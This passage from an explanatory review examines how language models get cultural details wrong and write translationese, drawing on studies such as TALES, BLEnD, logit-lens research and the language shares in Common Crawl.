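Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people also had a median of one more error than stories set in larger towns or in cities of over a million. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased most. For example, one story placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a Manipuri war hero, at the Polo Ground, but it stands in Khongjom. Logical errors showed no consistent trend. This pattern would be expected if the models' training data included less about small towns, since poor plotting shouldn't depend on the setting. Every model except Aya made more errors for small towns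 than for the biggest cities. However, different people judged the towns and the cities, so differences in strictness could have contributed.

### How far to trust the 88%

Only one annotator read each story, so nobody knows how many of the marks a second reader from the same town would have accepted. One annotator objected to dosas at a Tamil lunch because people traditionally eat them for breakfast. Many restaurants serve them all day, and another reader might have accepted the sentence. The instructions also encouraged marking by asking for anything that seemed "weird or out-of-place", whether or not it was a mistake. Dropping every error that a validator rejected, as *JuICE* does for its answer key, would have shortened the list.

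The prompts also raised the counts. The researchers based them on a model of culture as layers of symbols, heroes, rituals and values, so the stories are about weddings, festivals, prayer services, and tourists who learn unfamiliar traditions. In one prompt, they ask how the events of a wedding "uniquely reflect the local and cultural traditions". A human writer given this task would also use clichés. A business email or a story about a lost key in the same town would mention fewer rituals and probably contain fewer errors about them. The 88% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often one attentive local finds fault with a story about local traditions, but not of how often chatbots misrepresent India in general.

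### Stories for five African communities

A study from Africa suggests that similar faults occur elsewhere. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to judge 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes. The readers were Hausa from northern Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo from Kenya, AmaXhosa from South Africa and Xichangana speakers from Mozambique. Each judged about 40 stories for their own community, so about four people read each story. They also discussed the stories in 15 two-hour sessions. The stories were in the language people use for formal writing in each country, which is Portuguese in Mozambique and English in the others.

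The researchers describe eight ways in which stories went wrong. Some closely resemble the Indian categories, but others are more specific about what the model did:

- Substitution: *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, turned up in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories. Kenyans eat much the same porridge but call it *ugali*.
- Hallucination: a story treated *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as a food. Another advised Hausa readers to boil their *tuwo shinkafa*, a rice dish, instead of frying it, though nobody fries it.
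- Norm violation: a patient wore a hat to a hospital appointment, which a Mozambican reader considered disrespectful.
- Register conflation: the Portuguese was fluent but used the gerund as Brazilians do (*estou comendo*, "I am eating", where Mozambicans would normally write *estou a comer*).
- Forced insertion: a single Kikuyu name appeared in a story whose other details belonged elsewhere.
- Omission: an AmaXhosa reader called one text "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

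Stereotyping and contradictions between text and picture complete the list.

Readers marked 9,386 passages of text as either fitting their culture or not, and judged 14% not to fit. That is fewer than two per reader and story, compared with 5.42 in *TALES*, but the stories in this study had only four short paragraphs and weren't about tradition. In the pictures, readers judged 26% of the marked areas not to fit.

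Readers of the same story also gave it an overall score from 0 to 100. Agreement was good among Hausa readers (0.81, where 1 is perfect), moderate among Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu readers (0.60 to 0.63) and poor among Mozambican readers (0.33). The Mozambican readers disliked nearly everything, with an average score of 24.5, and differed on which stories were worse. These results give some reassurance about *TALES*, since readers' overall opinions of a story are often similar, but they don't show that readers would mark the same sentences.

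### One plot for many countries

Omission is hard to count because there is nothing in the text to mark. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, measured something close to it. They illustrate the problem with two versions of a story about honesty. In one, Mark buys a sandwich at a coffee shop in Chicago after baseball practice. In the other, Biren buys a samosa at a tea shop in Bangalore after cricket. Both notice they have too much change and go back to return it. Every detail is plausible, but the two stories differ only in their nouns. A story that started from Indian life might instead have an auto-rickshaw driver turn back through Mumbai's traffic to return a passenger's bag.

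The researchers had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They then removed the words most closely tied to each nationality until a program trained to guess the nationality could no longer do so. They had to remove only 9% to 17% of the vocabulary. The remaining text was more alike across nationalities than the original stories, and the same sequences of several words recurred.

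This is good evidence that the models reuse a common template, though "9% to 17%" refers to distinct words, not the amount of text. The prompts also made repetition likely because they gave only a topic and a nationality, and human authors who write about honesty for children may reuse plots too. A comparison with children's books from the same countries would show how much of the repetition comes from the models. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, were also fairly weak.

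### Tests of recalled facts

Most studies of cultural knowledge test models with questions instead of having them write. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses 500 questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. For each place, five local people answered every question. In the short-answer version, a model's answer is correct if it matches any of theirs. In the multiple-choice version, which is always in English, the wrong options are answers from other countries.

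*BLEnD* tests whether a model knows what people in a place usually do. Locals often differ; on average, 3.16 of the five people who answered a question gave the most popular answer. In 2024, the tested models averaged 79% on short-answer questions about the United States and 12% on those about Ethiopia in Amharic.

Those scores are out of date, and newer ones on the same questions may be too high. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, ran a competition on an extended set of the questions. They suspected that some models had been trained on the original set, because a few teams got perfect scores for China, so they based the main results on 17 new combinations of language and place. The best team averaged 59.5% on short answers, and the best score on multiple choice was 94.8%. GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt did about as well, with 59.5% and 92.7%. The table shows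 GPT-4.1's scores in per cent for six places.

| Place and language | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 | 94.3 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 | 93.2 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |

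GPT-4.1 did better in French, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic than in English, and worse in Basque, Irish and Moroccan Arabic. Myung and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, with models doing better in English than in low-resource local languages.

The short-answer scores probably understate how often the models answer correctly. The scoring program simplifies word forms and then looks for an exact match, which works badly in languages with many word endings. People who checked one team's Persian answers rated the system 18 points higher than the program had. The winning team gave GPT-5.2 relevant documents but only tied with GPT-4.1, an older model, which also suggests that the scoring limits how high a system can score.

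In *CaLMQA*, Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) collected 1,471 questions that people from a particular culture are more likely to ask. They chose questions that need long answers because a paragraph can leave things out in a way a one-word answer can't. They took the questions for 11 languages from web forums, while native speakers wrote the questions for 12 low-resource languages, such as Fijian and Kirundi. They also added 51 questions that don't depend on culture, mostly about science, and translated them into the other languages.

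Native speakers of five languages rated three models' answers to ten cultural and ten culture-independent questions. An answer to a culture-independent question had a 67% chance of getting a higher rating than an answer to a cultural one. Claude 3 Opus got the top rating for 56% of its culture-independent answers and 32% of its cultural ones. Missing content predicted low ratings better than factual errors did, which fits the complaints that the African stories left things out. But each language had only one annotator, and science questions may be easier for reasons unrelated to culture. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

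### Knowing a fact and using it

In the *BLEnD* competition, GPT-4.1 scored 93% when it could choose from a list and 60% when it had to produce the answer. Guessing and strict scoring explain some of this gap, but seeing the answer in a list also helps the model recall it. A model writing a story has neither a list nor a question to prompt it, so it could describe the wrong food at an Odia wedding even if it knows what the guests eat.

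*TALES* tested this by turning the marked errors into questions. A language model drafted the questions from the annotators' comments, and 61 people checked and corrected them, leaving 568 in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. The researchers gave all the questions to the six models and also reported each model's results on the questions drawn from its own stories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

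| Model | English, all | English, own errors | Indian languages, all | Indian languages, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3 | 72.2 | 71.2 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 58.1 | 61.7 |
| Aya | 69.4 | 72.2 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| Average | 76.9 | 76.3 | 59.8 | 59.6 |

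The researchers conclude that a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the errors, and that the models probably fail to apply what they know. The best evidence is that, in English, the models could answer about three quarters of the questions about things they themselves had got wrong.

However, a question gives a model more help than a story does. In one story, *pakhala*, a dish of fermented rice, is served at an Odia wedding. The question based on it asks which of three dishes is typically not served at wedding feasts. This wording reveals that one dish is out of place and narrows the options to three. Picking *pakhala* may therefore reflect prior knowledge of the custom, or an inference that plain fermented rice is the least festive of the three.

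Models can also guess. In English, 43% of the questions are true-or-false or multiple-choice. If the multiple-choice ones have three options on average, blind guessing would get about 17% of all English questions right and 12% of those in Indian languages. Corrected for guessing, the models knew roughly 72% of the answers in English and 54% in Indian languages. Faulty questions, on the other hand, might have cost even a perfect model points. When two people checked the same question, they agreed only 68.5% of the time on whether it had a single correct answer.

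The questions also lack a comparison group, because every one comes from an error that one of the six models made. Nobody knows how well the models would answer questions about details they got right. If they answered 95% of those correctly, ignorance would still be an important cause of errors. There is a hint of this in Gemini's English results, where it missed 22% of the questions about its own errors but only 14% overall.

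The conclusion is weakest for Indian languages, where the models got about 40% of the questions wrong. Aya got 63.5% of the questions about its own errors wrong, and the simplest explanation is that it lacks the knowledge. The other models may be able to give some of the facts only in English. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, had models write out their knowledge of five countries, and the results were better in English even for Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic culture. But the English and Indian-language questions in *TALES* come from different stories, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure the effect of language alone. For example, more of the Indian-language questions may be about spelling and grammar, since those errors were so common.

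A cleaner test would ask for the same fact in both a short and a long answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, did this in English with 3,000 general facts from Wikipedia. They asked 16 small models for each fact alone and then for five related facts at once. Nearly all the models were more accurate on the single questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. This supports the idea that models fail to use facts they have learned. But the models got a fact wrong both times more often than they got it right both times, so missing knowledge mattered too. A larger model would presumably have fewer gaps in its knowledge.

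The clearest case of unused knowledge involves facts that any chatbot knows, such as a country's units and currency. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use those of the user's country. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac and then asks what temperature a picture shows. The answer should be in Celsius, while an American should get Fahrenheit. With one clue, the models named the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly with more clues. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering, the stronger models nearly closed the gap, so they must have known both the country and its units but failed to connect them.

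Choosing units is much simpler than describing a wedding, because a country usually has one correct answer and the model needs only that fact. A story needs many facts, some of them obscure. The result on units therefore shows that models can fail to use facts they have learned, but it doesn't show how many of the errors in *TALES* arise this way.

The stories in *TALES* named the place, but users writing in their own language often don't. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found that models answer less accurately without it. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, as an American would, but it correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher on English questions that named the country than on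 questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali that didn't, and 68 points higher for a small Aya model in the Bengali comparison. Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the difference.

Naming the country had drawbacks in stories. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without a sentence in the prompt about where the user lives. The versions written with that sentence resembled one another more, although for GPT-4o the increase was small enough to be due to chance. A language model that compared the two sets also judged these versions more stereotypical. *TALES* named the place in every prompt, which may have prevented some inaccuracies but also caused some of the mentions of filter coffee.

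## Text that reads as if translated from English

A story can have every local detail right and still read like a translation from English. Llama 3.1 ended a Chinese school essay about a ping-pong contest with *shènglìzhě bèi xuānbù chūlái*, "the winner was announced". Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, point out that the phrase is grammatical but too formal, and that Chinese writers rarely use this passive.

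Martin Gellerstam introduced the term translationese for this quality in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. In his classic example, a translator can render "a silly thing happened" word for word as *en fånig sak hände*, but Swedes would more naturally write *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened". According to *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026), Gellerstam didn't regard such traces as a sign of bad translation. Later researchers found that translations also tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than other texts, whatever the source language. Some of what makes a chatbot's text seem translated may therefore be its blandness rather than the influence of English.

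### What a reader notices

The signs range from the order of words to the commas:

- Word order and rhythm: Chinese normally puts a phrase like "in this task" before the verb. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, give an example in which a model left it at the end of the sentence, where English has it.
- Calques, which are phrases copied piece by piece: "hidden costs" becomes *gömda kostnader* in Swedish. The verb *gömma* is for hiding physical objects, and the Swedish expression is *dolda kostnader*.
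- Pronouns: a Spanish verb ending usually shows who is acting, so a text that repeats *ella* ("she") in every clause sounds laboured. French speakers wash "the hands" (*lave-toi les mains*), not "your hands".
- Punctuation: Spanish headings capitalise only the first word and names, and Spanish lists normally have no comma before *y* ("and").
- Advertising formulas: *Suchen Sie nicht weiter* on a German hotel page is "Look no further" in German words. *Festivalfeeling pur*, which a professional writer replaced, is only partly English-shaped.

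Removing these traces can take more than swapping a word. One Swedish version of "Let's take a look" is *Låt oss ta en titt*, in which every word matches the English. A Swedish editor might change it in three steps:

1. *Låt oss titta*. A plain verb, "look", replaces "take a look".
2. *Kom så tittar vi*, literally "come so look we". "Let us" is rather solemn in Swedish, so an invitation replaces it. The verb now stands before "we", as Swedish grammar requires after *så*.
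3. *Kom så kollar vi*. The casual verb *kolla* ("check") suits two friends looking at a second-hand bicycle.

The final sentence shares no words with the first. Both are correct Swedish, and a lecturer might well prefer the first, so the choice also depends on register.

### Comparing word and sentence patterns

A single English-looking phrase proves little, because native speakers sometimes write such phrases too. Guo and colleagues asked people to rate how natural individual texts sounded, but the raters found this hard, so the researchers compared large collections of text instead. They had six models describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, Chinese and French, and checked how far the models' vocabulary differed from that of the Wikipedia articles in the same language.

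Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P gives the share of each word in the human texts, Q its share in the model's texts, and M the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

where the sums run over all words. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if the texts have no words in common. Take the two Swedish words for a gift, the casual *present* and the more formal *gåva*. Suppose people use *present* 90% of the time and a model uses it 50% of the time. M is then 70% for *present* and 30% for *gåva*, and the divergence is 0.15. A reader might accept any one *gåva*, but the measure picks up the model's overuse of it.

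Human texts also differ from one another. Two samples of human Chinese diverged by 25.9%, while human Chinese and Llama 3.1's Chinese diverged by 33.3%. The gap between these figures was 7.4 percentage points in Chinese, compared with 7.3 in French and 3.7 in English. Qwen2, from a Chinese company, did worse in Chinese than Llama 3.1, with a divergence of 37.1%. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because its developers included machine-generated text in pretraining.

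Divergence shows that a model's Chinese is unusual, but not that English is the reason. The order of the parts of speech is better evidence. The table shows how often three patterns occurred in 40,000 word sequences of the same length.

| Pattern | Native English | Native Chinese | Llama 3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, conjunction, adjective ("blue and white") | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb ("it was built") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
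| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition ("at the end of") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

In each case, Llama's Chinese falls between native Chinese and English. The researchers picked these patterns because they show English influence, so the table illustrates that influence but doesn't measure how much of the text it affects.

### Training a program to recognise translations

Another way to measure translationese is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained one for each of five languages. For German, Spanish and Greek, they used passages of about 2,000 tokens from European Parliament speeches, half of them originals and half human translations from English. For English, they used original speeches and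 translations from ten other languages. For Pashto, a low-resource language, they used short passages from Pashto Wikipedia and human translations of English Wikipedia articles.

The classifiers relied on features that have little to do with a text's topic, such as sentence length, the frequency of pronouns and punctuation marks, and part-of-speech sequences. On human texts outside their training data, they were right more than 99% of the time in four languages and 87.5% of the time in Pashto.

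Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 (70B) then continued speeches from their opening sentence. The classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages and 56.6% of its Spanish passages as translated, compared with 37.6% and 34.7% for Llama. When the same models translated English speeches into German, the classifier labelled every passage as translated. The text they wrote directly in German therefore resembled translation much less than their actual translations did.

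The classifier must label every text as native or translated, even if a chatbot's text is neither. English output is a useful check because it can't be a translation from English. The classifier still labeled some of it as translated, which suggests that part of the effect comes from how models write in any language. But when Valentini and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cleaner set of speeches by confirmed native speakers, the English effect almost disappeared, while German output still scored 18 to 26 percentage points higher than English. The evidence for translationese is therefore stronger in German than in English, where it may be mostly noise in the data.

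The German figures could still be somewhat too high. The opening sentences came from English speeches, so the models apparently had to continue translated sentences. A model that imitates the style of its prompt would write more translationese in this test than it would for a German user.

The classifier also detects signs of translation that readers may overlook. Frequent use of *auch* ("also") is one of the strongest signs that a speech was originally in German, while *äußerst* ("extremely") suggests a translation. The models mostly avoided *äußerst* but used *auch* about as rarely as translators do. Few readers would notice how rarely *auch* appears, though they might notice an odd *äußerst*.

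Native speakers on the research team also labelled single sentences without knowing where they came from. The German annotator thought 37.5% of Llama's sentences were translated and none of Gemini's. The Spanish annotator thought 28.6% of each model's sentences were. These percentages fit samples of only seven or eight sentences per model, and a sentence contains far fewer clues than a 2,000-token passage. It is plausible that people overlook most of what the classifier finds, but this comparison can't show it.

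### Whether models compute in English

One proposed cause of translationese is that models do much of their work in something like English and convert the result into the user's language at the end. To test this, researchers read the model's intermediate results with a technique called the logit lens. It works as follows:

1. The tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers (8,192 of them in the largest Llama 2).
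2. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 80 in this model, and each layer adjusts the numbers.
3. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.
4. Researchers carry out this comparison early, for example after layer 50, to see which token the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

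Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, showed Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then had it translate *fleur* ("flower"). The last layer correctly produced the Chinese *huā*, but middle layers produced the English "flower", although the prompt contained no English. In such tests with the largest model, layers 1 to 40 produced nothing recognisable, English dominated in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese took over in the last ten. The same order appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, so it isn't limited to translation.

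These tests used single words, mostly nouns. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four newer models write whole sentences. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a calm lake, its middle layers produced "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French words appeared, but not the English for grammatical words such as *du* and *le*. The researchers checked whether the English equivalent of each output word had appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it had appeared for 71% of the words from Gemma 2, 69% from Mixtral, 55% from Llama 3.1 and 41% from Aya 23, which has the most multilingual training of the four.

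Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal computations. To push a model towards writing about love, for instance, a researcher can subtract its vector for "hate" from its vector for "love" and add the difference to a middle layer. Vectors made from English text changed the topic of Dutch, French, German and Mandarin sentences more reliably than vectors made from text in those languages. This shows that the English-like middle stage affects the output and isn't just an artefact of the logit lens.

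Later work suggests that English is not always the pivot. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found that a smaller Aya model, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, activates several related languages when it translates, while models trained mostly on one language rely on a single pivot. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* examines models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. In the early and late layers, the choice of sub-networks depends on the language, but in the middle layers it is similar across languages. The models also perform better in languages whose tokens take routes similar to those of English tokens. This finding concerns task performance, not how natural the text sounds.

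Wendler and colleagues themselves doubt that the middle layers contain English. The logit lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary. If a vector represents the idea of a flower, the lens will return the closest word, which in a model trained mostly on English is likely to be "flower". Most of the information in the middle-layer vectors also had little to do with any particular word. They conclude that the model works with concepts that are biased towards English. Schut and colleagues argue that English vectors wouldn't work best if the space were neutral between languages. This is a good argument against a neutral space, but English vectors could also work best in a space of concepts that leans towards English.

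This dispute matters less to readers than it might seem, because the text could come out the same either way. A model could write the Swedish *njuta* for "enjoy", where a Swede would say *tycka om*, whether it starts from the English word itself or from a concept shaped by the word's English uses.

The larger problem is that none of these studies checked whether the words readers mark as odd are more likely than others to have passed through English in the middle layers. A word can pass through English and still come out idiomatic, as *huā* does. The hypothesis could explain calques, since nouns and verbs often pass through English, but it is a weaker explanation for a shortage of *auch*, because small grammatical words mostly don't.

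### Training on translated text

The other proposed cause is that models learn translationese from translated text. This is especially likely in post-training, which includes instruction tuning, where a model learns from example requests and answers. Few languages have large collections of such examples by native writers, so developers often machine-translate English ones.

*Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) provides the most direct test. It measures which of two Swedish sentences a model prefers, before and after instruction tuning on translated examples. One set of pairs, such as *Låt oss ta en titt* and *Kom så kollar vi*, comes from a popular book about English influence on Swedish. Other sets contrast a real idiom with a plausible fake, or a correct sentence with an incorrect one. For instance, Swedes compare "apples and pears",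 so the fake idiom replaces pears with oranges, as in English.

A model's preferred sentence is the one with the lower perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each token in turn. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The main test uses only pairs in which the native version is clearly better and both sentences have the same number of tokens, because sentence length can distort the comparison.

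The table shows the percentage of the time that two models preferred the better sentence. AI Sweden's Llama has 8 billion parameters and SmolLM has 135 million. Both started as mainly English models and were then pretrained further on data that included Swedish. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | AI Sweden Llama: before | After | SmolLM: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native phrasing over translationese | 82.1 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 50.0 |
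| Real idioms over fakes | 94.1 | 88.9 | 81.8 | 68.4 |
| Right word over wrong word | 90.2 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 80.6 |
| Intact sentences over ones with a missing or misplaced word | 98.6 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.9 |

The larger model kept its grammar but lost most of its preference for native phrasing. Its right answers on 134 translationese pairs fell from 110 to 80, a drop too large to be due to chance. SmolLM's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, even though the prompt for translating its examples had requested natural Swedish and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese.

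The experiment did not compare the model with the same model tuned on examples by Swedish writers, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from translation and how much from instruction tuning in general. Kunz suggests that the formal, technical style of the examples contributed, since many of the native alternatives are colloquial. *Kom så kollar vi* would be out of place in almost any set of model answers, translated or not. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) did compare native and translated examples, but on tests of knowledge and comprehension. For two of its three models, adjusting the training could close the gap between the two on some of these tests.

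The pretrained models also showed some translationese before any instruction tuning. AI Sweden's Llama ranked the English-shaped sentence higher in 18% of the pairs, including the one with *gömda kostnader*.

A second test, by Kunz and colleagues, gave more mixed results. They collected 600 lines from film subtitles, each with a literal machine translation into Swedish and a more idiomatic version by a native speaker. AI Sweden's Llama chose the native speaker's version in 56.7% of cases before instruction tuning and 52.8% after it. Across eight pairs of models, however, the score rose in six and fell in two, but on the earlier book pairs it fell in six of the eight.

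A likely reason is that many of the machine translations in the subtitle set contain outright mistakes, such as "dope watch" translated as a watch for drugs. A tuned model may get better at avoiding such mistakes but worse at choosing between two correct sentences, and the total score would hide both changes. Most of the other models' developers also haven't said how much translated Swedish they used, if any. Only AI Sweden's model is known to have had translated examples, and its score fell on both tests.

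In the subtitle set, all 16 models chose the native Swedish less often when the prompt included the English line and asked for a translation than when they saw the Swedish alone. The best model's score fell from 58.3% to 48.7%. English text in the prompt therefore encourages Swedish that reads as if translated, which matters for writers who draft in English and have the chatbot translate the result.

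Two further studies support the idea that models pick up translationese from their training text. Li and colleagues asked expert translators to mark unnatural passages in a widely used set of examples for training translation models. In 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones, more than a fifth of the text read as translationese. Two models that the researchers trained on cleaned-up examples produced more natural translations. GPT-4 could evidently write more natural text than it did when asked simply to translate, since experts found substantial translationese in 43% of its direct translations but in only 25% after it had revised them.

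Kunz's *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) examines the reverse case, the influence of other languages on English. It trains small models from scratch on English text machine-translated from 24 languages. Because the models are trained only on English, any foreign influence must come from the translations. When trained on about a gigabyte of text each, all of them scored lower on a test of English grammar than a model trained on original English, which scored 75.4%. The model trained on translations from Swedish came closest with 74.4%, and the one for Javanese scored 69.0%. Models generally scored higher when the source language's grammar was closer to that of English.

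The models also predicted translated text better if its source language was similar to that of their own training text. Kunz takes this to mean that each source language leaves traces that survive translation and training. The correlation is weak (about −0.25), and shared subject matter may explain part of it. For example, the text translated from Telugu is full of personal names, and the models that predicted it best were trained on translations from Kannada, Tamil and Urdu, which may mention many of the same people. The grammar scores are better evidence of a lasting effect. But these experiments concern pretraining in very small models, so they show only that translated text can leave traces. They don't show that chatbots acquire those traces in post-training.

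### Which cause has better evidence

Training on translated text is currently the better-supported explanation of what readers notice. When researchers changed the training, the choice between native and English-shaped sentences changed too, and this choice is close to the one a professional writer makes when editing. The research on middle layers shows convincingly that many models lean towards English internally, but it does not extend to the finished text. The two causes can also operate together, and a model that leans towards English may need more native text to offset that tendency.

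Neither explanation accounts well for the results in Greek and Pashto. Valentini and colleagues expected more translationese in languages with less training text, but found less in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. They suggest that models are trained on fewer translations in Greek and Pashto. However, Kunz and colleagues note that translations make up a large part of the web text in low-resource languages. A model that computes in English should also have more trouble with Pashto than with German. The Pashto result may reflect the classifier more than the models, because some of the Wikipedia articles it learned to treat as native could be translations.

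Translated examples are also a better-supported explanation for translationese in small open models than in the chatbots most people use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their post-training data, and they can afford to pay native writers in many languages. If they do, their chatbots' remaining translationese may come mainly from pretraining or from the English-leaning middle layers.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would tune one copy of a pretrained Swedish model on answers by Swedish writers and another copy on the same answers after machine translation into English and back. The content would be nearly identical, so any difference in how often Swedish readers marked the two models' texts as unnatural would come from the translation. If both copies still wrote *gömda kostnader*, the cause would have to lie earlier, in pretraining or in how the model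 represents meaning.

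## Why English-heavy training gives uneven quality

Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has published copies of web pages since 2008. English accounts for about 41% of the pages in its recent crawls, and no other language reaches 7%. This imbalance is the usual explanation for uneven quality, but quality also depends on how developers filter the text, how the tokenizer splits it, how the languages share the model's limited capacity, and how post-training changes the model's writing.

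### Pages and speakers

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares of 30 languages in a 2026 crawl beside their numbers of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column of the table follows from the other two, assuming a crawl of a billion pages.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | about 270 |
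| German | 135 | 5.98% | 440 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99% | 45 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 1,150 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 55 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 18 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 6 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 650 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 1 |

A billion pages would include about 11.5 million in Czech and 11 million in Indonesian. That is more than one page per Czech speaker, but only one for every 18 Indonesian speakers. A model learns from the pages regardless of how many people speak the language, so on quantity alone it should write Czech and Indonesian about equally well. English has fewer pages per speaker than German, Czech or Basque, but its advantage is its total number of pages. Tagalog has so few pages partly because much of the Philippine web is in English.

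These shares are rough. Common Crawl identifies the main language of each page with a program that recognises 160 languages, so a page in any other language gets the wrong label or none. Burkert and colleagues warn that the program probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer. The crawl also differs from the web as a whole, and Common Crawl acknowledges a bias towards English. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, from an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at about 20% of the web and Hindi at 3.8%. Hindi makes up only about 0.2% of Common Crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), a project that collects Indian-language web data. The crawl's shares matter more for training because developers can only use text they can collect.

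Developers then decide how much of each language to include, and few publish the result. The published figures show even more English than the crawl does:

- Llama 3 used only about 8% non-English text.
- *Apertus* (2025), an open model whose training data covers 1,811 languages, set aside about 40% for languages other than English.
- *MrBERT* (2026), a model for European languages that analyses text and doesn't write it, used 4.12 trillion English tokens out of 6.11 trillion, or 67%.

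These shares count tokens while the crawl's count pages, so the two are only roughly comparable. For models without published figures, *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the language mix by having a model generate text without a prompt and counting the languages it produces. The researchers could check the method against Llama 2, one of the few models with a published breakdown, but a chatbot's post-training could easily distort such an estimate.

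When text runs out, a developer can have the model read the same text again, but each repetition teaches it less. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, include this in a formula for how well a model learns a language. If a language has U different tokens and the model reads D tokens in total, with D larger than U, the text counts as

U × [1 + (1 − exp(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ],

where λ sets how quickly the benefit fades. Suppose λ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. A billion tokens of Swahili read five times then count as 2.7 billion, and no number of repetitions would make them count as more than 3 billion. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each had less than 0.3% as many tokens as English, so this limit matters in practice.

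### Translated and filtered text

Small languages have less text, and much of it is translated, as Kunz and colleagues noted. Even Wikipedia, usually one of the better sources, can be misleading. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has about six million articles, more than the German one, because a program called Lsjbot generated most of them from databases. A developer who only counted words would wrongly consider Cebuano well supplied. In 2025 Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition after its administrator found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles, many with machine translation.

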